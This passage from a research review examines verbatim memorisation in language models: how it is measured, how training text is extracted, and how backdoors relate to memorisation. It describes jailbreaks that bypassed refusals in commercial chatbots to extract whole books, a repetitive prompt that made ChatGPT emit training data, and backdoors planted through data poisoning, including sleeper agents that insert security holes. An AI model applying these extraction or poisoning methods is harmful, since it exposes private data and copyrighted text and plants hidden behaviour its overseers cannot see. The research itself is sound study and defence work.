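Much of what language models memorise is hard to defend in this way. Reciting a software licence or a website's cookie notice lowers the training loss, but few people want a chatbot to do this. Storing a randomly generated access key does not help the model predict any other key. Feldman's argument also concerns examples that appear once, whereas most text memorised verbatim appears many times in the training data.

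Feldman would answer that a learning algorithm cannot tell a useless singleton from a useful one. The survey *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023) makes the same point about mislabelled and low-quality examples. But a developer can often recognise useless examples, such as access keys and card numbers, by their format and remove them before training.

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, provide some evidence that a model can do without much of this text. They predicted which sequences a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model would memorise during fine-tuning, deleted the riskiest 1%, 5% or 10%, and fine-tuned the model again. Memorisation fell substantially, with almost no loss of general performance. This suggests that not all memorisation is necessary, but Feldman could still be right that some is, because an average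 score can hide worse performance on rare cases, where his theory predicts the damage.

### When memorisation is excessive

Deciding that a model has memorised too much takes a measurement and a norm. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, provide a suitable measurement. They compare the probability p(x) that the model gives a text x with the probability p_ref(x) from a reference model, which stands for general knowledge of the language:

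memorised bits ≈ log₂(p(x) / p_ref(x)), or zero if this is negative

If the reference model gives the ten-digit phone number a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ and the trained model gives it 1/2, the trained model has memorised about 32 of the number's 33 bits. A common phrase scores close to zero because both models give it a high probability. Morris and colleagues call this quantity "unintended memorization". The name refers to information specific to the dataset, so it also covers a passage that an attacker planted on purpose.

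Memorisation is **excessive** when a model has stored a specific sequence, beyond what general patterns explain, and its ability to reproduce the sequence breaks a privacy, confidentiality or copyright requirement. That requirement has to come from outside the model, because a model can memorise the same number of bits about a company's helpline number and a private person's mobile number, although only the mobile number is a secret.

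Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hubble*, a study of memorisation in purpose-built models, that European data protection law gives people rights to access, correct and erase their personal data. They also note that copyright generally protects the expression of facts but not the facts themselves, and that American courts have not yet settled whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. Cooper (2026) adds in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a sound finding of memorisation does not show that the output could replace the original in the market, which is a separate question in copyright law.

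With both parts of the definition in hand, three kinds of recall look quite different:

- **Facts.** A model learns that Paris is the capital of France from many differently worded sentences, and users want it to. *SoK: Memorization in General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2023) describes such memorisation as necessary for answering questions. The exception is a private fact. Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrased biographies rather than exact copies and could still recover personal details, so a model can leak a fact without having memorised a fixed sentence.
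- **Widely repeated text.** *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) calls the recall of such text recitation. It is usually harmless for licences and scripture, but a popular novel can be both widely copied and under copyright.
- **Private, secret or protected text that appeared once or a few times.** This is the clearest case of excess. A customer's password gains nothing from being in a model, and its owner had no reason to expect it there.

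A model can also complete a text that it never saw in exactly that form. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) took 1,000 sequences that a model had memorised, removed every exact copy from the training data and trained a new model. The new model still completed a significant fraction of them word for word. Many of the memorised documents were licences, and the new model probably learned the sequences from near-copies and standard phrasing. Deleting one copy of a record may therefore not stop a model from reproducing it, and a correct completion does not prove that a particular document was the source.

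### Repetition, model size and prompt length

Early studies of existing models linked memorisation to repetition in the training data. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often training sequences reappeared. A sequence that occurred ten times in the training data reappeared about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once, rather than the ten times expected if the models had matched the frequencies in their data. In the smallest model, doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled the rate at which training sequences reappeared.

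Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave each model the start of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. Among GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, a tenfold increase in size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points. Larger models might simply be better at guessing, so the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different data. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, against 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of the GPT-Neo model's correct completions came from memorisation. The researchers deliberately included a lot of repeated text in the sample, so these rates are much higher than the share of the whole dataset that the models had memorised.

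Longer prompts also drew out more memorised text. The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. Unlike the other causes, prompt length affects how much stored text the model reproduces, not what it stored during training, so a test with short prompts can miss memorisation.

These models are old and small by current standards, but newer models show the same effect of size. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that the memorisation rate grew with the number of parameters, N, as N^0.39 to N^0.83, depending on the dataset. A model ten times larger would memorise about 2.5 to 7 times as many sequences.

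### How much a model can hold

Larger models can memorise more data. Morris and colleagues measured this capacity by training small models on random strings of tokens. These strings contain no patterns to learn, so the models could improve their predictions only by storing the data. The amount stored grew with the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

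Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for random data in another set-up. The figure depends on the architecture, the training and the data, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Even the highest of these estimates leaves a modern model far too small to store its corpus. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

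- capacity: 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes
- capacity per training token: 28.8 billion ÷ 15 trillion ≈ 0.002 bits

A model whose training data far exceeds its capacity cannot memorise most of it, and has to rely on patterns that many documents share. In experiments by Morris and colleagues on real text without duplicates, models memorised less of the average sequence once the data exceeded their capacity. With enough data, they completed training passages no more often than passages they had never seen.

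The average is a poor guide to any one document, however. A capacity of 28.8 billion bits could hold about 870 million random phone numbers at 33 bits each. If a novel of 100,000 tokens needed 3 bits per token beyond what general knowledge of English supplies, it would take up 300,000 bits, about a hundred-thousandth of that capacity. The limit on capacity therefore prevents a model from memorising everything, but it does not protect a particular person's records or author's book.

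### What controlled experiments have established

Studies of existing models cannot fully separate the effect of repetition from the effects of other properties of the text. For example, repeated passages may also be simpler. To isolate the effect of repetition, Wei and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and inserted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions into the data. They randomly assigned each text to be inserted 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up at most 0.08% of the training tokens. Because the assignment was random, differences in memorisation between the groups were effects of repetition.

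The experiment confirmed that repetition and model size both increase memorisation, and showed that a larger corpus reduces it. With the same number of copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. In the smaller corpus, 16 copies were enough for an attacker who knew most of the person's details to infer a missing one with nearly 100% accuracy. An attacker who knew only the name did much worse.

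This dilution seems at odds with the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor regardless of the size of the corpus. They mostly enlarged the model along with the corpus, which may partly explain the result because larger models need fewer repetitions to memorise a text. Model size cannot fully explain it, though, since doubling the data for a model of fixed size also made little difference to the backdoor. A short rule linking one rare trigger to gibberish may be easier to retain than the exact wording of a biography.

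Wei and colleagues also varied when the text appeared in the training of models with 1 billion parameters. The finished models had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter of training. They memorised more when the text appeared only in the last quarter than when it was spread throughout. This fits the overwriting that Eichin and colleagues observed. *Apertus* (2025), which describes an openly documented model, reports hints of the opposite, with earlier insertions leaving stronger traces. But that model was trained with a modified loss that skips some tokens to prevent memorisation, and its recall stayed near baseline throughout, so this evidence on timing is weak.

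Whether one appearance is enough depends on what counts as memorisation. A single copy of a test question measurably raised the accuracy of Wei and colleagues' models on some benchmarks, but exact reproduction took more copies. For Wikipedia passages in the 8-billion-parameter model with the smaller corpus, four copies produced a detectable drop in loss, but verbatim recall rose detectably only at 16. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, likewise concludes that verbatim memorisation takes substantial repetition, and that many apparent one-off cases are reconstructions of standard templates. The rare sequences that Eichin and colleagues studied show that memorisation is still possible with little repetition, though unlikely.

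### Repeated passes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so each private record makes up a larger share of the data, and developers often train on it several times. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, inserted email addresses and phone numbers into a fine-tuning dataset between 1 and 50 times and trained four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on it. They then gave each model the text before the private detail and checked whether the model produced the detail.

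With ten copies, Gemma 2 revealed 88% of the details and Llama 3.2 revealed 64%. Gemma 3 revealed almost none with ten copies but 62% with 50. To rule out differences between the details as the cause, the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 2, using the same 50 details at every number of copies. Gemma 2 revealed 0% with one copy, 36% with five, 90% with ten and 98% with 50. Every run made three passes through the data, so ten copies meant 30 exposures. A company that fine-tunes a model on support tickets could easily repeat the details of a customer who writes often that many times.

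Models memorise some kinds of data more readily than others, even in a single pass. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a Pythia model for one pass over a million sequences from each of six sources, and excluded text that the model could already recite. The model memorised 0.015% of the sequences from general web pages, but 4.6% of those from a collection of company emails, where signatures and standard phrases recur.

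### Why a foreseen flaw can still be unintentional

Developers can now predict much of what a model will memorise during fine-tuning. Borkar and colleagues trained a classifier on the results of one fine-tuning run, using only features of the text and of the model before fine-tuning as inputs. In most tests, it ranked a randomly chosen memorised sequence above a randomly chosen unmemorised one at least 90% of the time. When applied to new datasets, the top-ranked 1% of sequences included more than 90% of those that models went on to memorise from general web text, but less than 10% of those from chatbot conversations.

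A developer who has such a list and trains anyway knows that the model will memorise private text. The flaw is still unintentional in origin, because the developer foresees the memorisation but does not aim for it. One test of intent is whether the person would consider the training a failure if the result did not occur. An attack has failed if the poisoned model does not respond to its trigger, whereas the developer of a customer-service model loses nothing if it does not store a customer's phone number. Foresight does affect blame, and a developer who ignored a clear warning may well be negligent.

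The distinction between intentional and unintentional flaws holds even when developers encourage memorisation. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that 16 passes through a set of worked solutions produced near-perfect memorisation, whether the set contained 200 examples or 3,200. Reasoning performance stopped improving at about the same point, so the paper suggests using memorisation as a signal to stop training. A developer who follows this advice wants better reasoning. If one of the examples contains somebody's address, the model stores it as a side effect. But an employee who copies the address into the dataset 50 times to retrieve it later has planted an intentional flaw, even though the resulting weights might look much the same.

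## Measuring memorisation and extracting memorised text

Researchers infer memorisation from the text a model produces or the probabilities it assigns, because nobody can find a memorised passage by reading the model's weights. A test can miss text that the model has stored, or count text that the model produced for another reason, such as copying it from the prompt. Researchers generally consider the second error worse, so most published figures are deliberately conservative.

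### Completing a training passage

In the most common test, the tester takes 100 tokens from a passage in the training data, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix), and checks whether it produces the next 50 (the suffix) exactly. Fifty tokens are about 37 words. Two writers can easily write the same five words by coincidence, but each further word multiplies the number of ways the text could have continued, so an exact match of 37 words is very unlikely unless the model has stored the text.

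Testers usually run this test with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token. This takes little compute and gives the same output every time, but it can miss memorised text. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. The model's greedy output matched the first 36 tokens of the suffix. At the next position the correct token was only the second most probable, so the output left the original text and never returned to it, and the greedy test counted the suffix as not reproduced. Yet when the model picked each token at random from the 40 most probable options, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the entire suffix. Commercial chatbots usually pick tokens at random in a similar way, so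 their users may see memorised text that the greedy test missed.

### Counting repeated attempts

Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no result with a probability. Let q be the chance that the model produces the exact suffix in one attempt. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens:

q = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

Each token's probability depends on the prefix and on the correct tokens before it. A tester who can see the model's probabilities can calculate q by running the passage through the model once, without generating any text. For ordinary text, q is close to zero, because even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would produce the full 50-token suffix only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰).

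The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − q, so the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. This gives:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

An attacker needs n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q) attempts to have a chance p of succeeding at least once, where q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If q is 1%, a 90% chance of success takes 230 attempts. For the Pythia passage, where q is 16.2%, it takes 14. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 continuations of each, and the observed frequencies matched the predictions. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in their tokens over a series of steps instead of strictly from left to right.

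How small a q should cause concern depends on the secret. Someone who wants to read a novel will not sort through hundreds of wrong versions of every sentence, but a thief can try each candidate card number with a payment service, so one success in 230 attempts may be enough. Hayes and colleagues deliberately set no general threshold, and suggest that developers compare n with the number of queries an attacker could make.

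### Allowing for small differences

A model that copies a text perfectly except for one comma fails an exact-match test, although the copy may do just as much harm. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all continuations that differ from the true suffix by no more than a few tokens. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model produced the exact suffix with a probability of 14.3%. Two slightly different versions had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the total was at least 35.8%.

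A passage has too many near-copies to check one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, over a trillion continuations differ from a 50-token suffix in at most two places. Estimating their total probability by sampling can take about 100,000 attempts per passage. The researchers instead use a form of beam search, which extends several promising continuations at once and drops the least probable at each step. They then add up the probabilities of the surviving continuations that are close enough to the original. The search misses some near-copies, so the sum is a lower bound on the true risk, but it takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

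For OLMo 2, a model with 32 billion parameters and published training data, this method raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Some passages that the model would never reproduce exactly had a more than 85% chance of being reproduced almost exactly.

### Canaries and exposure

These tests rely on text that was already in the training data, and a tester cannot always tell how predictable that text would be without memorisation. Carlini, Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Secret Sharer* (2019) by adding unique strings, called canaries, to the training data and testing whether the model memorised them. A canary might be "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. Because the digits are random, a model can predict them better than chance only if it has memorised them.

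After training, the tester ranks all one billion possible nine-digit numbers by the probability the model gives them, and sees where the planted number comes. The score, which the researchers call exposure, is:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the canary)

If the canary ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits. If it ranks thousandth, its exposure is about 20 bits, and if it ranks in the middle, 1 bit. If the canary was not in the training data, its rank is random, so the chance of an exposure of at least k bits is 1 in 2ᵏ. Chance alone would give at least 10 bits for about one in a thousand such canaries, and at least 20 bits for about one in a million. Ranking a billion numbers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers estimated the rank from a sample.

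Exposure can reveal memorisation that is too weak for extraction. A model may rank the right number first but give it a probability of only one in ten thousand, so an attacker who only reads the model's output would rarely see it. Exposure also measures memorisation of the canary, not of a real secret. A customer's address may be easier to memorise than nine random digits, or may appear more often in the data. Testers can make the score more representative by using canaries that look like the records they want to protect, as Noor and colleagues did with the email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier.

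### Membership inference

In membership inference, a tester tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data, without recovering it. The simplest method is to measure the model's loss on the text and guess that the text was in the data if the loss is low. But a model also has a low loss on simple or formulaic text that was not in its training data. A better method is to compare the loss with that of reference models trained without the text, but training them takes a lot of compute when the model is large.

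Membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data, have worked poorly on language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan and colleagues, 2024) found that common methods did little better than guessing on Pythia models in most settings. Some apparent successes came from detecting the texts' dates, because the texts outside the training data were newer. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested a more compute-intensive method that uses reference models. In realistic settings, it still ranked a random training text above a random outside text less than 70% of the time, and many classifications of individual texts changed with the randomness of training.

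Even a better method would produce many false alarms when few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 documents were in the data, and that a method flags half of those 100 but also 5% of the others. It flags 50 documents correctly and 495 wrongly, so a flagged document has only a 9% chance of having been in the data. Membership inference is therefore weaker evidence than extraction. If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage without help, that is hard to explain unless the passage was in the training data, whereas a low loss can have several other causes. Membership can still be sensitive itself, for example if the training data consists of one clinic's patient records.

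### Early extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021) that an outsider could recover training text from a released model. They generated hundreds of thousands of samples from OpenAI's GPT-2 and used membership-inference scores to choose 1,800 that looked memorised. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that 604 of these contained text from the training data, including one person's name and contact details. Without that confirmation, the scores would have been weak evidence of memorisation.

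Later chatbots seemed safer than they were, because a model trained to hold a conversation tends to reply to a passage rather than continue it. The standard completion test largely failed on ChatGPT for this reason, but in 2023 Nasr and colleagues found that a simple, repetitive prompt could make it stop conversing and output training text unrelated to the prompt. They did not have OpenAI's training data, so they counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens with a large collection of web text. *Extracting books from production language models* reports that the longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

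### Books in open-weight models

The 2025 study of 200 books by Cooper and colleagues applied the probabilistic test to overlapping 100-token windows, starting a new window every ten characters from the beginning of each book to the end. They counted a suffix as extracted if q was at least 0.1%. The rates were low on average. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used as training data.

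Readers can infer almost nothing about a particular book from such an average. The table shows how much of two novels lay within suffixes that each model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on data that included Books3.

| Model | Book | q at least 1% | q at least 10% | q at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
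| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, was among the writers who sued Meta over its training data. The model had memorised hardly any of his book, so a finding about *Harry Potter* would not have helped him. The researchers conclude that claims about memorisation are poorly suited to class actions, because the facts differ from book to book.

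Two control experiments support these measurements. The researchers ran the test on books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting data for Llama 3.1, and could extract only copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books. In one of the books Llama had memorised, Phi 4 could complete only a few famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible, which appear all over the web.

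The percentages in the table do not show how much of the book someone could obtain by asking for it, because extracting each 50-token suffix requires the 50 tokens before it. An attacker would therefore need to have at least half the text already. The researchers' nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter* is separate and stronger evidence, since they supplied only the first few words. The copy scored 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. However, the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter, and the researchers' program had to insert the next chapter number to keep it going.

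### Books in four commercial models

An outsider testing a commercial model sees only its text output, cannot calculate q, and may run into refusals and filters. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., January 2026) tested four such models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The researchers gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and told it to continue the text exactly. If the reply was close enough to the original, they repeatedly asked the model to continue, without supplying any more of the book.

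Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first instruction. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get past a model's refusals. Theirs consisted of random changes to the wording and spelling of the instruction, which they repeated until one version worked. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Share of the book recovered | Longest nearly exact passage | Cost of the continuation requests |
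|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The share includes only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. This minimum is much stricter than the usual 37 words. The researchers needed it because they did not know what was in the training data, so they could rule out coincidence only by the length of the match. As a control, they tried a novel published in July 2025, after the developers had finished collecting data for all four models, and none of the models could continue it.

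*Harry Potter* was unusually easy to extract. Most of the researchers' experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less, even though the researchers had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced four whole books: *Harry Potter* and *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which are under copyright, and *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. Grok 3 produced only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, but that was still about 3,700 words.

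The researchers told the four companies about the results in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. By the end of November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface. The method still worked on some of the systems in December.

### What a low score means

GPT-4.1 leaked the least in the table and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the most, but Ahmed and colleagues reject using these results to rank the models' safety. They chose different settings for each model, such as the length of each reply, to extract as much text as possible, and each figure comes from a single run. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing two settings that discourage repetition greatly changed how much of the book they extracted. They also used the jailbreak on only two of the models, and it might have changed the results for the others.

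GPT-4.1's low score mainly reflects refusals. The model stopped at the end of the first chapter and wrote that the chapter was over. When the researchers restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and repeated refused requests, they recovered more text from several books. The model had therefore memorised passages that the main experiment did not reveal. This second method took more work and used more of the original text, so its results are not comparable with the other models' scores either.

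A fair comparison of memorisation across models needs the same passages, prefixes and decoding method for each one. The probabilistic test on open-weight models meets these conditions, so Cooper and colleagues can say that Llama 3.1 70B memorised more of *Harry Potter* than Llama 1 65B did. Their scores are also lower bounds on memorisation, because longer prefixes can extract more text. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with prefixes of 50 tokens, and nearly 80% with prefixes of 800 tokens.

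Training a model to be a helpful assistant can also hide what it has memorised. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. The base model reproduced passages of up to 2,680 words. The version that Meta had trained to follow instructions reproduced little more than a model that had memorised nothing might have. Fine-tuning that version further on Haruki Murakami's novels brought back most of the memorised text, even though the test books were by other authors. A developer who can extract little memorised text from a finished chatbot therefore cannot conclude that its weights contain little.

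### When the prompt supplies part of the text

Extraction can also overstate memorisation. In an extreme case, a tester asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence and treats the repetition as evidence of memorisation. In September 2026, Cooper argued that the main experiment in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* has a subtler form of this flaw.

Liu and colleagues divided 81 copyrighted books into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each excerpt at about half its length, keeping the events in order. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand such summaries into full prose. They then gave the models summaries of test books that were not used for fine-tuning and generated 100 versions of every excerpt. They counted a word in a book as reproduced if any version contained it in a matching run of at least five words, unless the same five words were also in the prompt.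 By this measure, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books.

Cooper, who co-wrote both book-extraction studies described above, objects that five words are far too few and that the summaries give away too much. In one invented example, the summary says that Frodo and his companion Sam decide to go down to the marsh. The model writes "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh", which happens to match eight words of the book. No run of five words appears in both the summary and the output, so the method counts the match as memorised text. Cooper also points out that in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% although no output contained a match of more than 20 words with the excerpt it was based on. Cooper accepts the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words, as genuine extraction.

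Liu and colleagues do not appear to have replied to Cooper directly, but the current text of their paper includes three analyses that bear on the objections. The first measures how much text matches by coincidence. Coverage averaged 11% when they compared a book with the outputs generated for a different book, against 35% when the fine-tuning used the same author's other books and 49% when it used Murakami's, so chance alone does not explain the results. But the prompts in this control summarised the other book, so they could not leak words from the book being scored. Cooper's proposed control would avoid this weakness by running the whole procedure, summaries included, on books published after the models' training.

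The second analysis tested for leakage by checking whether summaries that shared more words with an excerpt led to longer matches. They did not; all the correlations were below 0.1. However, the researchers looked only at the longest match for each excerpt, whereas Cooper is mainly concerned about short matches.

The third divides the covered words by the length of the match, and it largely supports Cooper. In the Murakami experiments, 77% of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and about 12% were in matches of 20 words or more. Since average coverage was 49%, matches of at least 20 words made up about 6% of a typical book, and matches of over 50 words about 3%. Some books had much more text in long matches. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in matches of more than 50 words, which neither coincidence nor a summary can plausibly explain.

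The experiments show that fine-tuning can make models reproduce long memorised passages, and most of the text of a few popular books, but not that the models had memorised half of a typical book. The method would also be an impractical way to pirate a book, since writing the summaries requires a copy of it. Cooper estimates that generating the GPT-4o outputs alone cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book.

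Extracting text from a model does not by itself settle questions of copyright. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) argues that a passage recited without the rest of the book does not compete in the same market as the book. The argument is persuasive for scattered passages, but much less so for the whole novels that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What only the developer can test

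Most of these disputes arise because outsiders do not know what a model's training data contained. The developer knows this, so it can draw random passages from the entire dataset to estimate how much of it the model has memorised. Outsiders have to guess which texts to try, and usually choose famous books. The developer can also count how often each passage occurs in the data and calculate q directly. It can test the base model, without the conversational training and output filters that hide memorised text.

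A developer with access to the data before training can also plant canaries, or leave a random selection of documents from every source out of training. Any apparent extraction of a left-out document is a false alarm, so the developer can measure how often the test gives one. Outsiders approximate this control with newly published books, but these can differ from the training data in more than their date.

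The difference between what outsiders and developers can check is largest for private information. Anyone can confirm that a model has recited *Harry Potter* by looking up the text. If a chatbot produces a stranger's name with a plausible phone number, an outsider may have no way to tell whether the model memorised the number or made it up, but the developer can search the training data for it. Publishing the data, as the developers of OLMo 2 did, lets anyone make the same check, but also exposes any private information in the data.

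Many companies are in between, because they fine-tune a model that someone else pretrained. They can run all of these tests on their own customer records, but they know no more than any other outsider about what the model memorised during pretraining.

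## Where backdoors and memorisation overlap

Some researchers treat backdoors as a kind of memorisation because ordinary training can produce both backdoors and memorised passages. Attackers can also combine the two by planting changes that make a model memorise or reveal more of other people's data.

### Backdoors as memorised elements

*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between memorising a whole training example and memorising an element that many examples share. A model that recites somebody's address when given the start of an email has memorised an example. A backdoored model has memorised an element, such as the odd word "tf", that appears in many otherwise different poisoned examples, always with the same answer. An element can also be a phrase, a sentence structure or a writing style.

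They worked mainly with classifiers, which assign each text a label such as "positive" or "negative". In their definition, a model has β-memorised an element for a target label if the following holds for every text x that lacks the element and does not already get that label:

P(model gives the target label to x with the element added) ≥ β

So β is a guaranteed minimum success rate for the trigger. Wang and colleagues also prove that an upper bound on the backdoor's error falls as the trigger appears in a larger share of the training examples. An upper bound does not show that a rare trigger must fail, but in their experiments the attack succeeded less often when the trigger was rarer. On one dataset, the success rate was 100% when 5% of the examples were poisoned and 89% when 0.85% were.

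If triggers have to recur, a defender can look for them in the training data. Wang and colleagues list the elements that appear in more than 0.5% of the examples, add each one to texts that lack it, and check whether the model's answers switch to a single label. They delete the examples containing any element that causes this switch and retrain the model. In one dataset, only 368 of 15,104 words were common enough to need checking. Across three datasets and four types of trigger, the method cut the average attack success rate on BERT, an early language model, from 93.41% to 11.20%. Accuracy on clean text fell from 92.74% to 91.89%.

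These results do not carry over easily to chatbots. The gibberish backdoor described earlier needed far less than 0.5% of the training data, so a cut-off at that level would miss it. That attack also depended on the number of poisoned documents, whereas the theorem concerns their share. The idea that a trigger must recur still applies, but a defender would have to check far rarer strings, and a pretraining corpus contains an enormous number of them.

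### Noise and backdoors in the same models

Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared backdoors and memorisation directly in *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*. They trained small models on number sequences or Wikipedia text, after altering a few training sequences in one of two ways. To add "noise", they made small changes at random positions, so a model could continue the sequence correctly only by memorising those changes. To add a backdoor, they replaced everything after a trigger with one repeated token. They then measured the share of altered sequences that the model continued exactly.

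The models needed fewer passes through the data to learn the backdoors. After training, a model of number sequences reproduced 34.73% of the noisy sequences and 99.50% of the backdoored ones. For a language model, the figures were 13.06% and 100%.

This is probably because the noise contains more information than the backdoor. The random changes in one sequence don't help predict those in another, so the model has to store each set separately, while all the backdoored sequences follow the same short rule. The experiment therefore compares an easy backdoor with a hard memorisation task, and a backdoor with a more complicated output might take longer to learn. The score covers only training sequences, so it does not show how well the trigger works on new ones.

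The backdoor and the memorised noise also responded differently to unlearning, which is meant to remove specific information from a trained model. In the language model, five methods eliminated the memorised noise but left the backdoor working 100% of the time. In the model of number sequences, three of the same five removed all or nearly all of the backdoor. A developer who has removed memorised text therefore cannot assume that the same method would remove a backdoor.

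### A stored sequence or a rule

A model reciting memorised text reproduces one stored sequence, whereas a backdoored model usually applies a rule to inputs it has never seen. For example, the sleeper agents triggered by the year 2024 put security holes into whatever program the user asked for, even if that program appeared nowhere in the training data.

The trigger and the response can even be missing from the training data, so that searching for them would find nothing. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models to give a secret response to a secret prompt by training them on other text that steered them towards it indirectly. This text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

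Some planted triggers are closer to memorised text. *EverTracer* (2025) describes one design in which many triggers lead to the same fixed answer, and another in which each trigger has its own answer, so that the model in effect stores a list of pairs. A model can also memorise some of the poisoned examples from which it learned a rule, and a scanner from Microsoft uses this memorisation to find backdoors. We therefore cannot tell whether someone planted a behaviour just from whether the model learned a rule or a sequence.

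Studies of models' internal workings offer some evidence that backdoors and recitation work in similar ways. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined models in which a trigger planted during pretraining switches the output to another language. They compared two lists of attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text: the ten most involved in processing the trigger and the ten that normally matter most for the output language. The lists shared three to six heads (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43), so the backdoor seems to have redirected an ability that the model already had.

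Recitation may also depend on both a cue and the model's general abilities. According to *Guess or Recall?* (2025), Huang, Yang and Potts found that certain tokens in a prompt trigger memorised text, and that the model fills the gaps with its ordinary knowledge of language. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) suggests that a small circuit controls when the model recites, while the text itself is spread across the model. It is therefore plausible that recitation and backdoors share components, but none of these studies tested this.

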